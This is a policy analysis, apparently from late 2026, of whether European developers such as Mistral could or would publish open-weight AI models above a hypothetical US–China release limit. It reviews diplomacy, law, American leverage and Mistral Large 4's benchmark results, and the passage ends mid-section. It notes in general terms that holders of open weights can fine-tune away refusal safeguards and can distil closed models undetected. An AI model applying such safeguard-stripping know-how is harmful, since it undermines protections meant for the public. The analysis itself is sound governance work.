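# Could Europe release the open-weight AI models that a US–China deal withheld?

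## What the scenario assumes, and where US–China talks stand

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them private and sell access to the model. Most of the strongest models of either kind come from the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments could stop the publication of the most capable weights almost everywhere. The most obvious exception is Europe, whose developers would not be parties to the agreement and might keep publishing. Whether they could and would want to depends on how good their models are, what European law allows, what they and their governments stand to gain, and how far the United States could obstruct them.

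No such agreement exists, and as of December 2026 neither government has announced negotiations for one. Both officially favour open models, but they opened a formal dialogue on AI during 2026, and specialists disagree about whether it should cover open models.

### Open and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users can also "inspect, modify, and run" the model "on their own infrastructure", according to an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026). Examples include DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5, from Chinese companies, and gpt-oss and Gemma 4, from OpenAI and Google (Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, The Wire China, 2026). Officials and journalists often call these models "open source", a looser term. Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service, usually an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers.

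If a government changes its mind after a release, it can still have a closed model withdrawn, but it can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two new closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* (2026), an analysis of US policy on model releases, recounts the episode and contrasts it with open weights. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, after negotiations, because Anthropic still controlled the only copies in use. If Anthropic had published the weights, people who had downloaded them could have kept running the models, and no single company could have recalled the copies.

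National website blocks do little to change this. China blocks Hugging Face, the largest Western site for distributing open models, yet Loke and Casper report that 41 percent of the models downloaded from it come from Chinese companies.

Safeguards also become unreliable once a model's weights are released. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the owner of a closed model can add filters, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who holds the weights can skip the filters and train the model further until it stops refusing. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, an article for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite a July 2024 US government report that users can modify a downloaded model without its developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to preserve the developer's controls. They call the security of such models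 an unsolved technical problem. Loke and Casper also cite findings that people with limited computing budgets can improve open models and direct them towards harm in biology and cybersecurity.

This is why even one publisher outside an agreement matters. A country can later stop selling a dangerous closed service, but once a developer publishes equivalent weights, they are available to everyone, including people in the countries that agreed to abstain.

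### The release limit

The scenario assumes a release limit, an agreement between the United States and China not to publish the weights of models above a stated level. Europe would not get their unpublished weights, so European developers would have to train and publish models of similar ability themselves. How hard that would be depends partly on how the two governments defined the limit, and recent US policy offers a partial precedent for three ways of defining it.

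One is a capability threshold. Officials would test a model, for instance on its ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and forbid publication if it scored too high. A US executive order of June 2026 already requires such tests and labels a model that crosses the line a "covered frontier model", but the label does not trigger a ban. A capability threshold would restrict models based on the danger they pose, but both governments would have to accept the same tests and the same cutoff. American officials have struggled to agree on these even among themselves. The framework they wrote to carry out the order does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

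A compute threshold would be based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Auditors can check these numbers fairly easily, but *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* points out that they do not prove a model is dangerous. A model below the threshold can still be capable, because developers can improve it through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department wrote a rule that put closed weights above 10^26 operations under export control, the system of licences for sending sensitive technology abroad, but exempted open weights. The department dropped the rule before enforcement began. A release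 limit based on compute would have to apply to open weights instead of closed ones.

The mildest form of withholding is a delay. Under the current US framework, a developer of a closed model may give the government up to 30 days of access before a wider release. At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of screened institutions for about 13 days in June. A US–China delay on open weights would presumably need to be longer, to give software makers time to fix the flaws a new model can find.

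Europe's possible contribution depends on whether the deal sets a fixed capability threshold or a delay. Suppose American and Chinese developers had to wait six months before publishing, and European developers trailed them by eight. The American and Chinese weights would already be public when the European model arrived, so releasing it would add nothing. If the Europeans trailed by four months, they could publish two months before the Americans and Chinese. Under a fixed threshold, even a slow European developer would eventually cross it and could then release models that no American or Chinese developer may publish. A threshold that rose with the frontier, the level of the most capable models at the time, would work much like a delay.

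### What would make Europe a haven

A haven is a jurisdiction from which a developer can legally and practically publish a model that the release limit bars. Even where publishing is legal, a developer may be unable to do it because it cannot get the chips to train the model or because the hosting site takes the files down.

A government could provide a haven by shielding publishers or merely by not forbidding publication. Suppose the French company Mistral trained a successor to its Large 4 model that exceeded the limit. A government that shields publishers would side with Mistral. It might refuse foreign requests to stop the release, supply public computing power, or accept a trade dispute. A government that merely does not forbid publication would have made no decision about the release. Its laws would contain no rule against it, perhaps because nobody drafting them had imagined a US–China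 limit.

On the day of publication, a government that deliberately shields the release of a model looks the same as one that merely permits it. The difference shows when Washington or Beijing complains, or when somebody uses the model in a serious attack. The shielding government has already accepted those risks, while the permissive one has to decide for the first time whether to accept them, and may close the gap that allowed the release. Even an accidental haven could still have lasting effects, because weights that had already been released would remain available.

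### The diplomatic record in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in mid-May. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of setting up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May a spokesman for China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US media reported that the summit's AI agenda had three items, including the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, though Loke and Casper note that neither government confirmed this. Although Bessent did not draw this conclusion, his aim, taken literally, conflicts with publishing powerful weights at all, since publication makes them available to everyone, including non-state actors.

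The next joint text instead backed open-source AI models with "strong security assurance". The 21 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), including the United States and China, signed this ministerial statement in Chengdu on 23 July. *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (The News International, 2026) quotes Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, who regards the shared support for trusted open-source AI as significant. She thinks the phrase about security gives hesitant governments a way to test and verify open models before they use them. The statement sets no level above which developers should hold weights back.

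In September Xi paid a state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that US and Chinese teams had already discussed AI at the preparatory trade talks. During the visit, the two governments committed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which differ slightly. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council kept the term AI and wrote "in November". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) observed that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super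 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) added that nobody had explained what each government would have to tell the other.

Bessent set out an agenda for the November exchange in a speech on the 10th. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, lists best practices for testing advanced models before release, human judgment over the technology, and the alert channel, but not open weights. A week later the talks were still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel.

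Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on basic guardrails for AI safety. Bessent said in an interview the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of the interview, he mentions neither open weights nor a separate session of the dialogue. There is no public confirmation that the promised exchange between officials took place, and no public sign that open weights came up. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

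### Two governments in favour of open models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says the choice between an open and a closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer" (quoted in Semafor), and it tells the federal government to create a supportive environment for open models. China's leading developers publish almost all their models, and its government treats openness as part of its industrial strategy. By November 2025, Werbach's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025) described the two countries as converging on support for open weights, but noted that the leading American laboratories published only their less powerful models. A release limit would therefore restrict China more, at least at first, because Chinese companies now publish their best models and most American companies already avoid doing so.

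The US framework for testing advanced models, which officials previewed to companies in August 2026, takes the same approach. It is voluntary, and the White House has kept the text private. According to Axios, it covers only closed models and includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. That exclusion may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported for the Daily Signal that officials at the August briefings told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

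Some American officials want to act against open models, but their target is Chinese ones. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence, and it circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, and the success of a new Kimi model in July 2026 revived them. By November the administration was weighing a milder measure that would require US companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage reliance on them without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

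These measures would restrict what Americans do with weights that Chinese companies have already published. They would not limit the release of weights, so Europeans could still download the same files.

### The story of an American cap

One report in July did seem to describe a limit on American open models. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* traces it to a Washington Post article of 13 July. The Post reported that the government and the AI industry were exploring a framework for open releases that could use the current ability of the leading Chinese open models as a reference point. A second-hand summary added that an American model below that line might be released faster. As the story spread, it became a claim that US models must not surpass Chinese ones.

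The evidence for that claim is weak, because the Post relied on a single anonymous source and no draft or official confirmation has appeared. Nobody has specified which abilities officials would compare. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported two days later that firms such as Reflection AI, an American developer, had recently pitched the administration a new framework for open models. The Post's source may have meant that pitch, though no report establishes the link.

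The reasoning behind the reference line still applies to Europe. Once a foreign developer has published weights of a given ability, a government that forbids its own companies to match them removes less risk and gives up more business than it would have before. Under a US–China release limit, that foreign developer could be European. One strong European release would weaken the case for the limit in both Washington and Beijing, and American and Chinese companies would surely cite it when they asked for permission to publish again. But according to the same analysis, a further model can still add danger if it is more reliable or easier to use than comparable models already in circulation.

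### Whether open weights suit an agreement

Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and Casper, a computer scientist, argue that open weights are an unusually good subject for US–China cooperation. Their first reason is that compliance can be verified. Agreements between rivals usually fail over verification, because neither side will let the other inspect its laboratories. When a model's weights are published, researchers anywhere can download it and test whether it meets a standard, so neither government has to trust the other.

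Loke and Casper also argue that cooperation is in both governments' interest. Both value open models, and a catastrophe involving one would bring a public backlash in both countries. Open models have trailed the closed frontier by only a few months, and that frontier now includes Anthropic's Mythos, which poses serious cybersecurity risks. Each government has also started examining the problem on its own. China's internet regulator has urged open-model developers to strengthen their security assessments, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models. Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group, followed by shared standards for high-risk open models and possibly, later, agreed red lines for both open and closed models. They concede that Chinese officials value open weights as a way to reduce the effect of US chip controls, and that either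 government might be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

The point about verification is sound for standards that published models must meet, but weaker for a ban on publishing. A breach would be easy to see because the files would be online, but by then the harm would be done. The paper also gives the ease with which open models cross borders as a reason for the two powers to cooperate. It is equally a reason to doubt that cooperation between only two powers is enough.

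MacCarthy and Schonander expect far less from the dialogue. They are responding to other analysts, including Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants agreements that would constrain AI development in China and, modestly, in the United States. They think technical experts should exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks rather than negotiate, and each government should then act for its own reasons. They would welcome joint work on securing open models but would keep open-source policy itself out of the talks. Their reasons are that Chinese officials would see pressure to restrict open models as a disguised attempt to hold back their industry, and that the United States does not restrict its own developers in this way. They also reject a trade in which China limits its open models in return for better chips. They allow that the talks might eventually cover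 restrictions on release, after the two sides gradually build trust.

Events since July fit Loke and Casper's account better. The September commitments were to talk and to send warnings, and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions resembles their preferred model, the 2024 declaration in which Biden and Xi each affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither leader made his restraint conditional on the other's. The first step Loke and Casper propose, a technical working group, is still achievable, since Bessent's plan to compare pre-release testing methods is close to one.

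Any release limit might well come through domestic law rather than a treaty. The US and China could consult each other, each restrict open weights under its own law, and announce the restrictions at the same summit. Developers would face the same limit as under a treaty, but European governments would have no text to sign or refuse, and a European company that released weights above the limit would not be breaking any international agreement.

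## Four views of what Europe would do

A European developer that isn't bound by a treaty could still choose not to publish its models, or be unable to. There are four main views of what would happen: Europe becomes a haven for open-weight models, American pressure prevents their release, Europeans choose to hold back, or European models are too weak for the choice to matter. The arguments here are reconstructions. Executives, researchers and think tanks hold many of the premises, but they mostly express them when writing about other subjects, such as Europe's dependence on American suppliers or a treaty against superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task), and they may not accept the conclusions.

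### Europe becomes a haven

1. European developers have, or soon will have, models above the release limit.
2. No European law forbids them to publish the weights.
3. When American and Chinese developers withdraw, people who want the strongest open models need a new supplier, so the reward for publishing rises.
4. At least one European developer would take that reward, and no government would stop it.

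Therefore a European developer would publish a model above the limit.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, comes closest to holding all of this. He told WIRED that customers want several sources of AI "so that nobody can turn you off", and that everybody outside the United States and China should take part in the open-source ecosystem. He also rejects the main reason for a limit. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that the American debate over AI safety has been a cover for his rivals' negligence, and that Mistral will not slow down. Mistral was still publishing weights in October, according to *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (Euronews, 2026). None of these remarks is about a release limit, and he might speak differently if one were in force.

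Several writers support the premise about reward. After Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June, Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of the Mozilla software project, argued that decisions made outside Europe can give or remove access to the most advanced AI. Baker's *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) adds that countries uneasy about China's plans may look for another supplier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* similarly predicts that other countries may choose "AI sovereignty over serfdom" even if the sovereign option is weaker. Sovereign AI here means AI that a state or firm can run without a foreign supplier's permission.

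Closed models would not meet all of this demand, because open models are often cheaper and companies can adapt them and keep private data on their own machines (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Hedlin worries that if the US stopped releasing open models, China would take over the market. If China stopped too, the same reasoning would favour whoever still released them.

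The argument depends most on the capability premise, because the reward goes only to a model that can replace the ones withdrawn. European advocates of open models tend to claim less than the argument needs. Linux Foundation Europe's *Open Source AI* says Europe can lead in open-source AI if it doubles its efforts. cep's *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models* describes European open models as adequate for most industrial uses. But a model that is adequate for industry can still fall far below a limit meant to stop, say, automated cyberattacks.

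CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that the EU's AI Act stops exempting open-source models once they reach high-impact capabilities. A publisher would then have duties to meet but would not be banned from releasing the model.

The haven argument needs just one developer to publish once, whereas American pressure or European restraint would have to work on every developer capable of crossing the limit. But there may be few such developers. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* says Europe largely lacks competitive models of its own, with Mistral as the exception. If that is right, Washington or a European government might have only one company to persuade.

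### American pressure prevents it

1. A European developer needs American chips, capital or online services to train a model above the limit and distribute it.
2. Europe cannot replace them soon enough.
3. Washington would cut them off, or credibly threaten to, in order to protect the deal.
4. European governments could not retaliate strongly enough to make Washington relent.

Therefore European developers would not publish above the limit.

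Few people dispute that Europe depends on foreign technology. Hedlin puts the American share of the world's computing capacity at about 75 percent. The Decoder cites a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which found that the EU relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80 percent of its digital products, services and infrastructure. *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a blog post by the software vendor Kilo, estimates that building a European chip-making supply chain would take seven to ten years, and notes that China had a domestic chip industry to fall back on when it lost access to the best American designs.

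Europe has assets to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers need, and European manufacturers could turn AI's discoveries into products. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, wants middle powers to use such assets. Middle powers are countries with economic weight but without the AI industries of the two superpowers. Even if they did use these assets, the United States would have more leverage, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a podcast episode from June 2026.

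European governments might not resist much. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, after initial opposition from France. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* treats Japan and South Korea's earlier decisions to join as a sign that middle powers, though they increasingly distrust Washington, habitually align with it when they have built no framework of their own.

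So the argument depends mainly on whether Washington would use its leverage. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, describes American AI policy as "whiplash", because the administration barred allies from Anthropic's models and then restored their access. American suppliers would also lose a customer if Washington punished a European company. And Washington would have to apply pressure before the release, because a chip embargo imposed afterwards could only punish the publisher and deter the next one. American officials would need to learn of the model in time and convince the developer that they would carry out their threats.

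### How proposed agreements treat outsiders

Published proposals for AI agreements show what such pressure might look like, although the most detailed ones would restrict the training of dangerous models, not the release of weights. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

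They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A US–China agreement without global enforcement would last until the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". That developer could be European, though the estimate is about progress towards superintelligence, not the publication of weights.

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put those between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model released in early 2025, took roughly four times the permitted maximum. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members could then impose sanctions and visa bans. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also lists restrictions on assets and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military operations against facilities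 developing superintelligence. Countries that joined would receive benefits including security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition containing both superpowers could attract nearly every other state.

These measures are poorly suited to enforcing a release limit. They would work better for a ban on training, because a country without chips can't train a dangerous model and so has none to publish. A release limit would let American and Chinese companies keep training such models and selling access to them, and a European company could want chips for the same lawful business. To stop a release, Washington would have to refuse chips to a company that had not yet published anything above the limit, or allow the sale only if the company kept its weights private.

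Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft treaty, has since examined what could make restraint impossible. In *The Closing Window*, he thinks an agreement could plausibly rest on the United States and China, "with each bringing in their respective allies". He names two changes that would undermine this: AI development could spread to more countries, or more states could stop aligning clearly with either power. A European haven would involve both. Barnett argues that one defection matters so much because the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, so governments can detect training far more easily than use.

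*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers form a coalition without waiting for either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition and limit imports of AI services from them. As an outsider pursued more dangerous research, penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its signatories made up at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. If Europe joined, it would be helping to enforce limits on other countries, which is hard to combine with serving as a haven.

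Proposals closer to the present US–China talks contain less about countries outside the deal. Loke and Casper's plan for open-weight standards, in The Wire China, is purely bilateral. That leaves a gap because, as Yang (2026) explains in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, most AI risk is not concentrated in a handful of states the way nuclear weapons are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a statement published by Anthropic that safety testing of open models would have to be global and include China to be effective. Global testing would cover Europe too, but it would not commit anyone to withhold a model that passed.

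### Europe holds back by choice

Scher and colleagues hope that most countries would willingly sign an agreement once they understood the risks. If the same were true of a limit on releasing open-weight models, Europe would probably withhold its models too.

1. The United States and China adopted the limit because they feared what anyone might do with weights above it.
2. European governments and developers share that fear.
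3. With American and Chinese developers abstaining, European restraint would keep such weights out of circulation.
4. People who fear a danger and can prevent it at a bearable cost will usually do so.

Therefore Europe would join the limit or observe it informally.

The deal would strengthen this argument. Today a European developer that withholds a model achieves little, because a Chinese company may soon publish a comparable one. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* quotes a version of this objection from the reporter Tony Peng, who thinks an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. The article rejects the objection and calls for some way to restrict dangerous open models. If the US and China both withheld their models, the objection would lose most of its force in Europe, because a European release might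 be the only source of weights at that level. The deal would therefore raise both the reward for publishing and the harm it could do.

Some European institutions already accept the principle of limiting open releases. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* recommends sharing capable models under suitable conditions, but withholding or restricting them when there is a credible threat of misuse. CEPS says Europe should use the months between the arrival of a new closed capability and its open equivalent to prepare its defences. Neither position commits Europe to following a limit set by Washington and Beijing.

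Much depends on whether Europeans share the fear, and governments and developers may well differ. Mensch does not share it in the form his American rivals express. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Amodei has called for slower frontier development so that safety research can catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agree. Mensch calls that debate a cover for negligence. Baker warns Europe against the idea that "secret is safer", arguing that closed systems hide mistakes and are harder to regulate. If developers think this way, restraint has to come from governments willing to bind their own leading company.

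Europeans could also doubt the motive behind the limit. American companies already keep their best models closed, and a limit would protect them from competition with free models. A European minister who worried about cyberattacks could still refuse to sign if they suspected that the deal served those companies.

### Europe has nothing worth withholding

1. The deal takes the strongest new Chinese weights out of circulation.
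2. European developers need such releases to keep up with the frontier.
3. They lack the chips, money and engineers to make up for the loss.
4. A European release matters only if the model is stronger than those American and Chinese developers may still publish.

Therefore it would make little difference whether Europe allowed publication or not.

Beijing could keep its side of the deal. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* concludes that the Chinese government can stop companies from releasing weights but has so far chosen not to. It might restrict releases even without a deal. The Decoder reports that Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including open ones, in mid-2026. A panel of experts had already suggested three tiers: developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, advanced technology would need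 a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or be available only within China.

This view depends on the premise about learning from Chinese releases, which is its least established. A developer can learn from someone else's open model by copying the methods in the accompanying paper, training the downloaded weights further, or using the model as a teacher for distillation. It can run the teacher on its own computers, where the model's owner can't cut off access. Kilo's blog suggests that teachers matter, since it describes leading companies as distilling models from larger ones of their own. Google, for example, distils its Gemini Flash models from the larger Pro tier. A developer without a large model of its own would have to use someone else's. CEPA observes that European startups are turning to Chinese open models, but building a product on a model is different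 from using it in a laboratory to train a rival.

Even a heavily dependent developer could keep using weights that had already been published, though these would become outdated. It could also train its own models on the outputs of closed models, as long as their owners failed to detect or prevent it.

The other shortages have more support. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* notes that Europe struggles to retain machine-learning engineers and that China leads in open-weight development. Leicht wants a group of allied democracies to build frontier models together, which he estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed, who interviewed him. Some people who accept that Europe is behind still think its choices matter. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open source AI critical for middle powers' global standing* expects the United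 States and China to go on dominating frontier models, but still urges European countries to make open-source AI a national priority.

This view applies better to a limit that rises with the frontier than to a fixed one, because even a slow developer would eventually cross a fixed limit. Barnett cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, a developer could match a model that needs 10^26 operations today with about 4 × 10^24 operations three years later. Progress might slow if the leading laboratories shared less of their research, but only a large slowdown would keep Europe below a fixed limit permanently.

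### Which views can be true together

The haven view and the view that Europe has nothing worth withholding can't both be right at the same time, but they could describe successive stages. Under a fixed limit, Europe might have no model to publish in the first year and a strong one in the fourth. Europe could also be a legal haven long before any developer was able to use it.

Europe could easily withhold models both because of American pressure and because of its own fear of open weights, and an observer would struggle to tell the two motives apart. A government that feared losing chips could cite safety as its reason for joining the deal, while one that feared open weights could blame Washington when its own developers complained. Only restraint that came from American pressure would weaken as Europe found other chip suppliers.

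Europe is also not a single actor. Governments that share the fear may have to deal with a developer that does not, and national governments may disagree with each other, as France did with its partners over Pax Silica. The haven view could then be right about some parts of Europe and the restraint view about others. Unless a common rule bound every country, one permissive country with a capable developer would be enough for a release.

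### The questions that divide them

Five questions separate the four views:

1. Capability: could a European developer train a model above the limit, and how much would the loss of new Chinese releases set it back? If it could not, the other four questions have no practical effect until it can.
2. Law: does European law allow a developer to publish such a model, and on what conditions?
3. Commercial incentive: would a developer earn more by publishing the weights than by selling access to a closed model, once its American and Chinese rivals had stopped publishing?
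4. Government policy: would European governments join the limit, tolerate a release or defend one? Much depends on whether they believe the limit is about safety.
5. Leverage: could the United States stop a release before it happened, and would it accept the cost of trying?

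## How close European open models are to the frontier

Mistral Large 4 is the best evidence of what a European developer can build. Mistral previewed it on 6 October 2026 and published its weights on 29 October. At programming, it was about level with the Chinese open models Mistral compared it with. On broader tests, it clearly trails the leading Chinese models, and the best closed models are stronger still. But a release limit might last for years, so how fast Europe is catching up matters as much as its position today.

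### Size and hardware

Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, but according to Mistral's documentation it uses only about 49 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), a review of the model, explains that the network contains 128 "experts" and runs four of them for each token, plus one that is always on. This design makes a large model much cheaper to train and run. Some reports give 52 billion active parameters because they also count the layers that turn text into numbers and back.

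Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, rounds the number to 4,000 and reports that training took roughly two months. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, described the hardware as a 10-megawatt cluster in France, "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

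Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral also published a compressed version that works on four high-end Nvidia chips. Any organisation that can afford one good server could use a European release of this size.

### Test results

Many of the published scores for Large 4 come from Mistral, which also chose the comparison models. The broadest outside check is *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a running comparison of open-weight models by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

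| Test | What it measures | Large 4 | Best Chinese open model in the comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming from a command line | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% | Mistral |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Whether a project's maintainers would accept the code | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% | Mistral |
| Cyber Index | Finding, reproducing and fixing security flaws | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57% | Mistral |
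| Intelligence Index | Nine tests, from office work to physics | 26 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Artificial Analysis |

The coding results amount to a tie, since leads of one point and less than half a point are too small to mean much. On a third measure, the Coding Agent Index, Mistral itself describes Large 4 as "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, though Large 4 uses 47 percent fewer tokens per task. Results also vary with the software that connects a model to the task. On another coding test, DeepSWE, Mistral's preview charts showed Large 4 one point ahead of GLM-5.3, but Franzen found different results on the test's live leaderboard, which uses each model's best published setup.

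Closed models are well ahead. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent on Terminal-Bench, compared with 41 percent for Large 4. Mistral also published blind comparisons in which human graders chose between two models' code. The graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 64 percent of cases each, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 56 percent, but they preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78 percent.

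Mistral's claims about cybersecurity go further than its evidence. Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". But in Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index, Large 4 scores 51 percent, behind two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56. GLM-5.3 Flash scores 50.

Scores on these tests also depend on whether a model refuses the task. One part of the Cyber Index, CyberGym-E2E, tests whether a model can find, reproduce and patch real flaws in open-source software. Stanciuc reports 79 percent for Large 4 and 74 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash, but only 29 percent for GLM-5.3, although "Flash" usually labels a smaller and cheaper version. Refusals may explain GLM-5.3's low score. At the preview, Mistral reported 82 percent for Large 4 on what appears to be the same test and called it the highest score of any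 model. It also acknowledged that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so the test can't show whether Large 4 is as skilled as those closed models.

Large 4 falls furthest behind in general ability. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked seven open-weight models above it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led with a score of 46, followed by Tencent's Hy4 at 35, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 33 and GLM-5.3 at 32. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Hy4 appears in Mistral's coding charts. One of the seven, Inkling 2 Small at 31, comes from an American company, Thinking Machines, so Mistral's claim to have the best open model built in the West no longer holds on this index.

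### Progress since Mistral Large 3

Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Mistral trained it on 3,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip. The cluster for Large 4 had about a quarter more chips but roughly three times the peak speed.

Artificial Analysis has since made its Intelligence Index harder, so Mistral's Large 3 and Large 4 have no directly comparable scores. Mistral Small 4 allows an indirect comparison. In a March 2026 post that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX republished, Artificial Analysis scored Large 3 at 23 and the newer Small 4 at 27 on an earlier version of the index. Small 4 scores 4 on the current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Large 3 would presumably score about the same or lower, so Large 4's 26 is a very large gain for less than eleven months. Some of the gain comes from Large 4 working through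 a problem before answering, while Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3* compares Large 3 with models that do not.

Mistral appears to have narrowed its gap with the leading Chinese open models, though its rivals were improving too. On the earlier index, Small 4's score of 27 was among Mistral's best in March. By the end of April, the leading Chinese open models had reached 54, twice that score and six points below the best closed model, GPT-5.5 (Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026)). Mistral now has 57 percent of Kimi K3.1 Pro's score and 74 percent of Hy4's. These ratios are only a rough guide, because index scores aren't proportional to ability. Six Chinese developers still have open models that score higher than Mistral's.

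No other European developer is close to Mistral. Artificial Analysis's list of the strongest open-weight models includes models from China, the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral is the only European company on it. Europe's capability in open models will therefore be Mistral's capability for the next year or so.

### How much computing the training took

An estimate of Large 4's training compute shows how much hardware a European developer needs and whether a compute-based limit would apply to the model. There are two rough ways to make this estimate.

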